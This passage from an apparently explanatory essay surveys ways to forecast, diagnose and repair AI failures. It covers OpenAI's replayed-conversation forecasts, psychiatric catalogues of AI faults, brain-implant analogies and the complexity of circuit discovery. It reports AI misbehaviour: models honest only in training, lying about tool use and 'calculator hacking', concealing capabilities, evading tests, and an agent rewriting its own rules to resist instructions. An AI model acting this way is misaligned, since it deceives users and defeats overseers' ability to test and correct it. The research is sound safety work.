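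An estimate like this would use an understanding of a mechanism to predict a hazard, whereas Reluplex's proofs needed no such understanding. An explanation of why a model behaves well could also show when it will stop. In his essay *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its answers in training would look the same as an honest model's, so counting errors there would not distinguish the two. Somebody who knew why its answers were accurate could predict that they would become less accurate after release.

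Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate, and so reduce a risk that has never appeared in any test. Wu and colleagues tried a harmless version of this by using their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

People need not be able to follow the explanation. The centre expects it to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible, and expects an algorithm to read it and calculate the probability. Most interpretability research, by contrast, tries to explain a network's internal computation to people.

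This work is still far from applying to large language models. The networks in the rare-event test have about 330,000 weights, while Christiano says today's largest models have trillions. More fundamentally, the error guarantees cover only networks with random weights, and training gives a network structure that random weights lack. By 2025 the centre had made partial progress on one simple case of trained networks, in which the network has a single, very wide hidden layer and only the last set of weights is trained.

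The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by its researcher Michael Winer, lists what else is missing. The centre hopes to watch a model during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, but it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. It also needs a way to handle real inputs, since nobody can write down a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Finally, somebody must define the failure precisely enough to calculate its probability, and guaranteed safe AI has the same difficulty with its specifications.

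Christiano says that nobody can use the inner workings of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to predict how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems. The only way to find out is to run it. He gives the centre about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the centre's researchers obsolete. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks it more likely than not that finding them won't be practical.

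### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a method that already works on its largest models because it doesn't require understanding the mechanism. It addresses the other weakness of testing, that test queries differ from real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. A third model grades these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader assesses the replies that users actually received.

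Their main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, with forecasts based on conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The team revised the forecasts after the release of GPT-5.4 but before looking at the outcomes. These five show how widely the results varied, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
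| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, but they were wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear. Instead it tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted rate.

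In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

The assumption that rates will not change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer than this baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. They were closer on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but developers don't know in advance which rates will change that much.

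Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors to the replay. When they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, most of the large errors remained, so a change in what users asked could not explain them. Without the differences between the replay and the real product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a technical mismatch, which they have since fixed.

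Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on files, websites and other tools that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could also cause the harm the replay is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model imitate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use. They tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the imitating model lacked those aids, the judge chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time.

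Replays can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, the misbehaviour was fairly common, and the team ran the search after the release.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's data, but they can replay public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of these conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

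Replays, like any other test, can easily miss rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a million replays would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including. They suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimate for that bias, as in importance sampling.

That would not help with situations that only the new model gets into. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

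## Treating AI failures as mental disorders, and the evidence from brain medicine

When forecasts miss a failure, developers have to deal with it after it appears, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) propose making this a regular branch of AI safety, with methods borrowed from psychiatry. They argue that AI is becoming as complex as a living system, which makes it less and less feasible to work out formally which states a system can reach. They expect the same of future AI with general human-like abilities. Doctors can't calculate what a brain will do either, but they still treat its disorders. Behzadan and colleagues therefore want to model harmful AI behaviour as mental disorders, then diagnose and treat it.

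The comparison to mental disorders fits some failures quite well. A system that learns by trial and error may find a way to earn high rewards that defeats its long-term purpose, and keep returning to it like an addict. But Behzadan and colleagues also count misalignment in general as a disorder, because it harms the system or its surroundings. This seems too broad, since a system that competently pursues a goal nobody intended may have no malfunction to diagnose.

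### Diagnosis, retraining and altered reward

Behzadan and colleagues describe diagnosis as detecting abnormal behaviour and then classifying it. To detect it, developers could look for statistical deviations, as security software does to catch intruders, or train a detector on simulated examples of each disorder. To classify it, they would need a catalogue of experimentally verified disorders, modelled on the manual that American psychiatrists use. Developers could also question the system as a psychiatrist questions a patient, examine its internal states as a brain scan does, or switch it into a debugging mode, which the paper compares to hypnosis.

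Looking for deviations works best for faults that develop after a healthy start. A detector that compares a chatbot with its own past, for example, will miss flattery if the chatbot has flattered its users since its release.

They propose two treatments for cases where developers can't simply reset the system, or want to keep the useful things it has learned. In *correctional training*, which resembles behavioural therapy, developers retrain the system in controlled situations so that new experiences counteract the harmful ones. In the other treatment, developers alter the system's reward signal from outside, much as antipsychotic drugs act on dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system.

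Behzadan and colleagues warn that either kind of treatment could backfire, because a small change to one part of a complex system can have unintended effects elsewhere. For example, deleting harmful experiences from an AI's memory might produce behaviour worse than the original fault. They conclude that treatments should interfere as little as possible.

This warning is a problem for their own argument. If a system is too complex for anyone to predict its behavior, the effects of treating it may be unpredictable too. Medicine deals with this by trying treatments on many patients and keeping the ones that help. Behzadan and colleagues propose a research agenda but report no such trials.

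### Catalogues of disorders

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) supplies the kind of catalogue they wanted, with 32 disorders in seven groups. A system that makes up facts has "Synthetic Confabulation", one that gets stuck in pointless loops of reasoning has "Obsessive-Computational Disorder", and one that hides its abilities has "Covert Capability Concealment". The names are analogies, and the paper doesn't claim that machines suffer.

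The catalogue suggests likely causes for each disorder, but it sorts the disorders by behaviour, so one name can cover faults that need different repairs. For example, the paper uses "Personality Inversion", in which a helpful system turns malicious, to describe both a possible effect of a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model and a chatbot whose user has talked it into playing a villain. Developers have to find and remove the trigger in the first case, and make the model better at resisting such requests in the second.

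A pilot study tested whether people apply the disorder names consistently. Twelve colleagues read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose one of three disorders for each. On average, they picked the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time. Two self-described experts reached an agreement score of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each person's own vote helps determine the most popular answer, so twelve people guessing at random would score about 48 per cent. Some descriptions also nearly state the answer. One mentions a "malicious twin persona", and one of its three options is a disorder that "spawns a malicious 'evil twin' persona".

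Another description concerns a 2023 incident in which ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The description states that the cause was a bug in the ordinary software that stored temporary data, but participants still had to choose a disorder because the form had no option for a software bug. They could agree perfectly on a disorder without learning anything about how to fix the bug. The paper also outlines treatments, such as rewarding a system for accepting correction, but tests none of them.

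In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) pays more attention to causes. He compares today's interpretability research to early anatomy because researchers can see structures inside a model but can't yet say which condition it has, how to distinguish that condition from similar ones, or how to treat it. To fill the gap, he outlines 15 subdisciplines and five layers of diagnosis. The layers cover a model's internals, its behaviour, its surroundings, the pathways between these, and changes over time.

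Only the layer for internals is complete. Its tool, Neural MRI, presents existing interpretability techniques as counterparts of five types of brain scan, and Jeong reports using it in four cases. The layers for surroundings, pathways and changes over time are still concepts, and he calls the part about treatment "entirely theoretical".

One of his examples shows why a diagnosis has to look beyond the model. An AI agent kept a description of its personality and rules in a text file. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of the changes itself. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against human instructions. The model's weights never changed, so a scan of them would have found nothing. Anyone who checked the file's history could identify the cause at once and restore the old version.

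### Telling a cause from a resemblance

In psychiatry, people can know a symptom well for a long time and still be wrong about its cause. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) gives the example of learned helplessness. In experiments, dogs that had received electric shocks they could not control later failed to escape from shocks they could have ended. For decades, researchers thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference.

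According to a rival theory, passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged shock, and an animal that can end the shocks learns to suppress it. Both theories predict the same behaviour in every shock experiment, so more of those experiments could not show which is right.

An intervention in the brain distinguished between two explanations of helplessness, that it is learned and that it is a default passivity which part of the frontal cortex has to suppress. Researchers silenced that part in rats while the rats were ending their shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness is learned, these rats should have behaved normally afterwards, because they had control over the shocks and so had learned nothing harmful. A day later, they were as passive as rats that had never had any control, as the second explanation predicts.

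Schulz and Scheuber ask for the same kind of evidence from anyone who says that a machine's state models a human disorder. The researcher must show that the machine's history caused the change, by comparing the machine with an identical copy that had a different history. The researcher must also rule out explanations that involve no human-like process, and show that the results fit one theory of the disorder better than its rivals.

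The main alternative explanation for a language model's apparent symptoms is its training text, which contains many descriptions of disturbed people. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its scores rose after it read about traumatic events and fell partway back after it read a relaxation exercise. The researchers attributed the decrease to the exercise.

Schulz and Scheuber showed the same texts to three models from other developers and asked how a person who had read them would score. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 could therefore have given the same answers whether it was in an anxious state or only producing a plausible continuation of the text, and the experiment can't show which.

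They then audited 43 published studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Most compared the machine with an unaffected copy. But no study of a text-trained machine ran a test that ruled out training text as the explanation, and only three tested a theory of a disorder against rival theories, with inconclusive results. Two AI models coded the studies and agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43.

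One of the audited studies was the auditors' own, and its design is the closest to the animal experiments. They trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all sixteen pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster than the other. The auditors acknowledge they haven't yet tested whether merely describing this history to an untrained copy would have the same effect.

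A developer who wants to prevent harm doesn't need to meet this whole standard. An agent that sabotages a project because it is imitating stories about paranoid people does as much damage as one that has something like paranoia. But the developer does need to know the cause, because the repair depends on it. A simple check is to start a new conversation without any earlier text, including notes the system wrote for itself. If the behaviour disappears, the earlier text was sustaining it, and removing that text is enough. Otherwise the behaviour is in the weights, and the developer has to change the model.

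### Symptoms that sustain one another

In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) look for a cause inside the model. They start from a theory that a mental disorder is a set of symptoms that trigger one another. For example, guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness back to guilt, so the loop can continue after its original trigger is gone.

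They tested twelve language models for such loops. In each model they identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to twelve symptoms, six of depression and six of mania. They could strengthen a pattern while the model was writing, which pushed its answers towards that symptom. The main experiment went like this:

1. The model answered the same 30 questions about its symptoms in each of 50 rounds. For each question, it saw its answers to the other 29 from the previous round, but not its previous answer to the same question.
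2. In rounds 1 to 25, the researchers strengthened one symptom.
3. In rounds 26 to 50, they stopped and measured which symptoms remained.

Strengthening one symptom of depression activated the others but had much less effect on the symptoms of mania. Many of the activated symptoms persisted in the second half. In separate simulations, strengthening a negative outlook made a model less helpful and more aggressive and deceptive.

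The researchers also told the models to answer in a normal, neutral way. This instruction worked less well when several symptoms were active together than when only one was, even after the researchers adjusted for how strongly the symptoms were active. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but combining symptoms weakened its effect more in larger models than in smaller ones.

This goes well beyond naming symptoms, because Lee and colleagues changed a suspected cause and observed what followed. Still, the symptoms' persistence has a fairly ordinary explanation. When the researchers stopped intervening, the model's input still contained 29 gloomy answers. In the experiment, one round can influence the next only through the text of those answers, so deleting them should break the loop. Lee and colleagues argue that a tendency to write consistent text can't explain the resistance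 to instructions, since text showing one symptom is more consistent than text showing several. They concede that they haven't cleanly ruled out every alternative.

None of this work compares a repair based on a psychiatric diagnosis with ordinary debugging, so for now the best evidence for the medical approach is its record on human brains.

### Implants that forecast seizures

Epilepsy is a useful test because engineers have built implants both to predict seizures and to interrupt them. Cook, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*, tested a predictive implant on adults in Melbourne with drug-resistant epilepsy and between two and twelve disabling seizures a month. Surgeons placed 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain. A portable unit showed a red light when a seizure was likely, a blue one when it was unlikely,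 and a white one in between.

According to *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019), the developers tried more than 5,000 ways of measuring brain recordings, kept 288, and had a computer choose the best 16 for each patient. They did not derive the warnings from a theory of how seizures start.

The developers also had to score the forecasts fairly, so they compared each algorithm with a random one that gave warnings for the same amount of time. A red light that is on 30 per cent of the time will coincide with about 30 per cent of seizures by chance, and one that is always on will coincide with all of them. Before this work, no group had conclusively beaten chance.

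Fifteen patients received the implant, and 14 completed the recording phase. In 11 of them, the algorithm beat chance and caught more than 65 per cent of seizures. Ten of those patients went on to use the lights for four months. For two of them, every seizure came during a red light, but each had only three seizures. Only five of the ten had an algorithm good enough for the blue light. It was right 100 per cent of the time in four of these patients and 98 per cent in the fifth. Warnings came an average of 114 minutes before a seizure, ranging from 5 minutes to 16 hours.

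False alarms were common. In two periods that DiLorenzo and colleagues show as examples of perfect sensitivity, 33 days in total, the red light came on 14 times and there were five seizures. The forecasts also went out of date, and many patients' algorithms needed retraining about every four months.

Despite the seizure warnings, Cook and colleagues found no significant change in their measures of clinical effectiveness four months after implantation. The study was too small to rule out a benefit. But a warning can help stop a seizure only if the patient can act on it, for instance by taking a fast-acting drug.

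The implants also showed how poorly patients knew their own condition. Their diaries listed between 0.06 and 13.5 times as many seizures as the device later recorded. One patient, who was drowsy in the mornings, was having many unreported seizures at night.

### Implants that interrupt seizures

The RNS System monitors brain activity where a patient's seizures start and delivers a brief electrical pulse when it detects a pattern that a doctor has programmed it to recognise. The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* from the FDA, the American regulator that approved the device, describes the aim as interrupting the pattern before the patient experiences a seizure. The device gives the patient no forecast, but it still relies on prediction, because the doctor expects that some of these patterns would grow into seizures. These predictions look only a very short time ahead, and the device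 can still work if most of them are wrong.

In the trial that Nair, Laxer and colleagues (2020) report in *Nine-year prospective efficacy and safety of brain-responsive neurostimulation for focal epilepsy*, the device detected such patterns about 1,000 times a day in the average patient. Before treatment, the patients averaged about 51 seizures a month, or fewer than two a day, so nearly all the detected patterns would probably have faded without causing a seizure. The unnecessary pulses did little harm. They added up to a few minutes of stimulation a day, and the researchers found no serious side effects from the stimulation itself.

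The best evidence that the pulses work comes from an earlier randomised trial with 191 patients, in which neither patients nor assessors knew whose device was active. According to *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation*, a review of such trials, seizures fell by 37.9 per cent with stimulation and by 17.3 per cent with sham treatment. The share of responders did not differ between the groups during this blinded phase.

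Results improved over the following years. Of the 256 patients who received the device in the early trials, 230 joined the long-term study and 162 completed all nine years. The median reduction in seizures was 58 per cent after three years and 75 per cent after nine. By then, 73 per cent of patients had at least halved their seizures, and 21 per cent had none in the last six months.

The long-term figures have no control group, and patients could change their medication during the study. The manufacturer, NeuroPace, funded and designed the study. The seizure counts come from patients' diaries, which the forecasting implant had shown to be unreliable. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only patients who completed the study, so the improvement isn't just due to patients who hadn't improved dropping out.

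Doctors don't fully understand why the treatment becomes more effective over time. If the device only interrupted seizures one at a time, most of the benefit should appear early. Nair and colleagues suggest that years of stimulation may gradually change the brain. Doctors could still use the device because they could adjust its settings for each patient and see whether the seizures decreased.

Most patients still had seizures, however, and about 12 per cent had a serious infection at the implant site. Sixteen patients died during the nine years, and the reviewers classed six of the deaths as definite or probable sudden unexplained death in epilepsy. The rate of such deaths was lower than in comparable patients without the device, but still far from a guarantee of safety.

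### A brain signal for recovery from depression

A brain recording can show when a seizure happens, but depression has no such clear event. Psychiatrists rely on interviews and questionnaires, and can struggle to tell a relapse from a bad week. Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, looked for a brain signal that would distinguish the two.

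In one study, electrodes deep in the brain stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, a region involved in mood, in ten patients whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. After 24 weeks, their average score on a standard depression scale had fallen from 22.3 to 7.3. Nine patients had improved by more than half, and seven were in remission. The study had no control group. *Intraoperative neural signals predict rapid antidepressant effects of deep brain stimulation* notes that a clinical trial of stimulation at this site had failed, although several smaller series of patients did well.

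The researchers obtained usable recordings from six patients. They trained a neural network on recordings from the five who recovered steadily, to distinguish the first four weeks from the last four. When they tested it on a patient it had not been trained on, it ranked a sick week above a recovered one about 87 per cent of the time. They then reduced the network's output to a single number for each week, which matched the patient's state according to the questionnaires in more than 90 per cent of weeks.

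The sixth patient improved and then relapsed. The signal crossed the threshold for illness in week 12, five weeks before the questionnaire scores showed the relapse. That would be enough time to adjust the treatment, but this is one relapse in one patient. The 90 per cent figure also relies on hindsight, because the researchers counted a recovery as stable only if it lasted, which a psychiatrist can't know at the time.

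One component of the signal, a rhythm called low beta, weakened during the first weeks of stimulation but ended up stronger than before treatment in all five patients. Somebody who had studied only the first weeks would have wrongly associated recovery with a weaker rhythm. An AI developer who judges a repair by the changes inside a model immediately afterwards could make the same mistake.

### Slow recovery as an early warning

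Another approach doesn't need to know what a disorder looks like in the brain. It relies on *critical slowing down*, a tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Suppose a person's mood is disturbed a little every day, and a fraction *a* of today's deviation from normal is left tomorrow. If the daily disturbances are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the person's mood is:

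σ² / (1 − a²)

With *a* = 0.5, the variance is about 1.3σ². With *a* = 0.9, it is about 5.3σ², roughly four times as much, although the disturbances are no larger. As *a* approaches 1, each day's mood also becomes more like the previous day's. A doctor could in principle see both changes in a patient's daily mood ratings before a relapse.

The evidence from depression is mixed. Researchers found the expected warning signs in one closely monitored man who relapsed while coming off antidepressants. In larger groups, the signs often did not appear before a relapse, and they sometimes appeared in people who stayed well.

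The theory gives some reasons for this. It predicts a warning only if a person's stability wears away gradually, so a sudden blow such as a bereavement can cause a relapse without one. Estimating *a* also takes many measurements. With 50 daily ratings and a true value of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.12, so a rise to 0.6 would be hard to notice.

### How far the comparison with patients holds

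Doctors can often help a brain that they can't predict in detail and only partly understand. This answers the objection that nobody can correct a system unless they can predict its behaviour. But the treatments work by trial and error and guarantee nothing, and doctors have advantages that AI developers may lack.

Epilepsy patients' seizure diaries are often wrong, but electrode recordings can correct them. Patients don't hide their seizures from the electrodes, and seizures don't change form to escape detection. An AI model's faults, however, may escape detection, either because the model recognises the test or because repeated retraining has favoured faults that the test misses. Experiments on models in which researchers have deliberately hidden faults can measure how serious this problem is.

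Patients also usually survive a failed treatment, so doctors can correct it afterward, as they do when they adjust the RNS System after a seizure. Correcting an AI system after it fails would be useless if the first failure did irreversible damage.

In other respects, AI developers are better off than doctors. They can make an identical copy of a model, try a treatment on it, and throw the copy away if it gets worse. They can also record everything the model reads and writes. But a brain disorder affects one patient, whereas a fault in a model's weights is present in every copy, and the same input could trigger it in thousands of places at once.

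## How hard it is to find the cause of a behaviour inside a network

The cause of a behaviour can be hard to find even though developers can read every weight of a model and record what every unit does, which no doctor can do with a brain. The case for diagnosis begins with the claim that predicting a system's behaviour takes too much computation. If finding the cause of a behaviour also takes too much, that claim is no reason to prefer diagnosis.

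Interpretability researchers often try to trace a behaviour to a *circuit*, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour on its own. To test a circuit, they switch off all other units or hold them at fixed values. The whole network is a circuit for everything it does, so a circuit is useful as an explanation only if it is small.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate the search with a toy network. It has six parts and two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts have the value 1, and 0 otherwise.

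| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | b |
| 2 and 3 | a |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if a and b differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 always cancel out, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals b. Part 1 alone is the smallest circuit.

An obvious way to look for the cause is to remove parts one at a time and put back any part whose removal changes the output. Part 6 can be removed. But removing part 2 leaves nothing to cancel part 3, removing part 3, 4 or 5 causes the same problem, and removing part 1 leaves an output of 0. The search gets stuck at five parts, although one part would be enough to produce the output. To get further, it would have to remove two parts at once, and in other networks it might have to remove many more. Six parts have only 64 subsets, but a network with 10,000 units has about 4 × 10⁶¹ subsets of 20 units.

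Parts 2 and 4 also form a circuit. If a is 0, part 4 equals b, and if a is 1, part 2 flips part 4 back to b. Neither part is enough alone. A developer who found this pair would explain the output differently from one who found part 1, and both circuits would match the network on every input.

### Hard questions about circuits and easier ones

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find circuits in networks made of plain layers of units. Deciding whether a circuit of at most k units gives the same output as the whole network on one given input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe is harder still. Even someone who already had the right circuit would have no quick way, in general, to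 confirm that it matches on every input.

Finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find one within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. The problem remains hard even if the method only has to be right with high probability, or if the network has few layers. Some other questions a developer might ask about a fault are hard too. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether removing at most k units can change the output for a given input.

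Proving that a network obeys a safety rule on every input is coNP-complete, and researchers believe that finding the smallest circuit that works on every input is even harder. So if worst-case intractability is a reason to give up on guarantees, it is also a reason to give up on this kind of diagnosis.

Diagnosis does have one advantage, which is that it usually starts from a failure somebody has seen. The developer then knows an input that causes the fault and can ask about that input alone. The developer may also not need the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues found a fast method for a weaker task, which is to find some circuit together with one unit it can't do without:

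1. Put the units in any order. With no units removed, the output is right, and with all of them removed, it is wrong.
2. Remove the first half. If the output is still right, try removing more units. If it is wrong, try removing fewer.
3. Keep halving the range until a single unit makes the difference between a right output and a wrong one.

This takes about 20 checks for a network with a million units, and two for the toy network with its parts in numerical order. Removing parts 1 to 3 breaks the toy network's output, and so does removing part 1 alone, so the method identifies part 1. But the circuit it returns is the entire network, and it would have identified part 2 instead if part 2 had come first in the order. The method finds a place to intervene but doesn't explain much.

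It is also easy to find all the units that are strongly active on one set of inputs but not on another, for instance on lies but not on true statements. Such a unit may be active during lying without causing it. Adolfi and colleagues note that the task stays tractable if intervening on each unit must also change the behaviour.

The paper uses these results to explain the mixed record of existing tools. One well-known tool removes a component whenever doing so barely changes the behaviour. Because this tool is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding circuits of the weaker kind. This would explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts, and why they can match the network on the inputs used to find them but not on others.

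### The type of model and the range of inputs

Some models are easier to explain than others. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared neural networks with two simpler kinds of model. One was the decision diagram, a generalisation of the decision tree. The other was the perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. They asked which inputs caused a decision, rather than which internal parts did:

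| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a perceptron, one can answer the last question by ranking the inputs by how strongly they favoured the decision, then checking whether the top k are enough. Neural networks are the hardest in every row, but the last question is hard even for decision trees, which people often recommend because they are easy to read.

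The difficulty of explaining a model's answer also depends on which inputs the explanation must cover. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers a decision tree that tells pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. An explanation might be a set of pixels that settles the answer whatever the other pixels are. It must hold even for pictures of cats, which nobody will show this classifier, so a developer may want to consider only realistic pictures. That requires a second model to recognise them, probably a neural network. The explanation must then take account of both models, and finding it goes from easy to NP-hard.

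If developers instead consider only the test data, they may get the wrong answer. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied a digit classifier that receives an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven of the blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were needed to determine every prediction on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images.

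Simas could establish this without running 4.3 billion images through the classifier, even though checking that a model doesn't need one of its inputs is coNP-complete in general. The classifier was built from decision trees, which divide the possible images into regions with one prediction each, so Simas only had to compare the regions. The evenness argument for the machine with 300 parts also used a known structure to make a hard problem manageable.

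### Circuits with guarantees

All these hardness results describe the worst case, so they don't show that circuits are hard to find in the networks that training produces. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing tools often give conflicting or unfaithful results. Those results could also be due to poor tools.

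Hadad and colleagues provide more direct evidence from small image networks. They remove parts of a network one at a time, and accept a removal only if a verification tool, α,β-CROWN, proves that the remaining circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every small change to a few sample images. For this proof, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input.

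They compared these circuits with ones that they had checked only on the sample images themselves. The sizes and times in this table are averages:

| Task | Parts in the network | Size when checked on samples | Share of those circuits that held for all small changes | Size when proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
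| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern all over an image. Checking on samples took less than a second, but most of the resulting circuits stopped matching the network under some of the small changes. The proved circuits were only slightly larger.

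Hadad and colleagues could sometimes show that a circuit was the smallest possible. They required the circuit to work for any values of the other units within a certain range. Under some conditions, adding units to such a circuit can never break it, which rules out traps like the one in the toy network. They then collected small sets of units whose removal breaks the behaviour. Every working circuit must contain at least one unit from each set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest selection of units that meets this requirement. Finding that selection is NP-complete, but modern solvers often manage it. In some runs on the digit network, the circuit they had found was exactly that size.

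So worst-case hardness did not prevent exact answers in a network of 31 neurons. A language model is far larger, and the verification tools the method depends on can't yet handle one. The circuits also make up a large share of these networks, with about half of the neurons in the digit network and nearly seven of the eight filters in the aircraft network. Listing that many parts explains little about how the network reaches its answer.

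A weaker guarantee is possible for larger networks. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples of the behaviour, and replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can produce a very different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing discovery method many times, dropping each example with probability p in each run. They keep a component only if its chance of appearing in the circuit is above a threshold τ. With high confidence, it then stays in the circuit after any r changes to the set of examples, where

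r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, r is 5.

They applied this to image networks such as ResNet-101 and to the smallest version of GPT-2. In the circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept units that respond to teeth and left out an unstable one that responds to birds. The language circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than the usual ones and were at least as accurate. But the guarantee covers only stability. If the discovery method makes the same mistake on nearly every selection of examples, the certified circuit will contain it too.

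Researchers often study a language model by training a simpler stand-in for part of it, whose units are easier to label, and reading the labels of the most active units. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a small rewording changes the topic indicated by the labels from cultivating a pathogen to workplace culture. Across five models, the average overlap between the 20 most active units before and after replacing one word with a synonym ranged from 37 to 79 per cent.

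The model itself may process the two sentences differently, so the stand-in isn't necessarily at fault. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21 per cent of such replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore used verification to limit how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates. Retraining one stand-in for GPT-2 lowered that limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 units that the unit would stay in the top 20 after a rewording. They had to check each layer separately because the tools can't yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model.

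### Correcting a fault without finding it

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviour is impossible to find efficiently even with full access to the weights, so better tools will not find every fault. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that such behaviour can sometimes be removed without being detected. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

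Their starting point is an idea from the 1980s and 1990s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program is meant to compute a linear function f on whole numbers that wrap around after 99, as hours do after 12. It gives wrong answers for an unknown fraction e of the inputs. Because f is linear, f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for every r. So instead of asking the program for f(x), one can pick r at random and compute

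f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

For example, let f(x) = 7x mod 100, and suppose the program wrongly gives 0 for x = 12. With r = 50, it gives f(12 + r) = f(62) = 34 and f(r) = f(50) = 50. The difference is −16, which wraps around to 84, the right answer.

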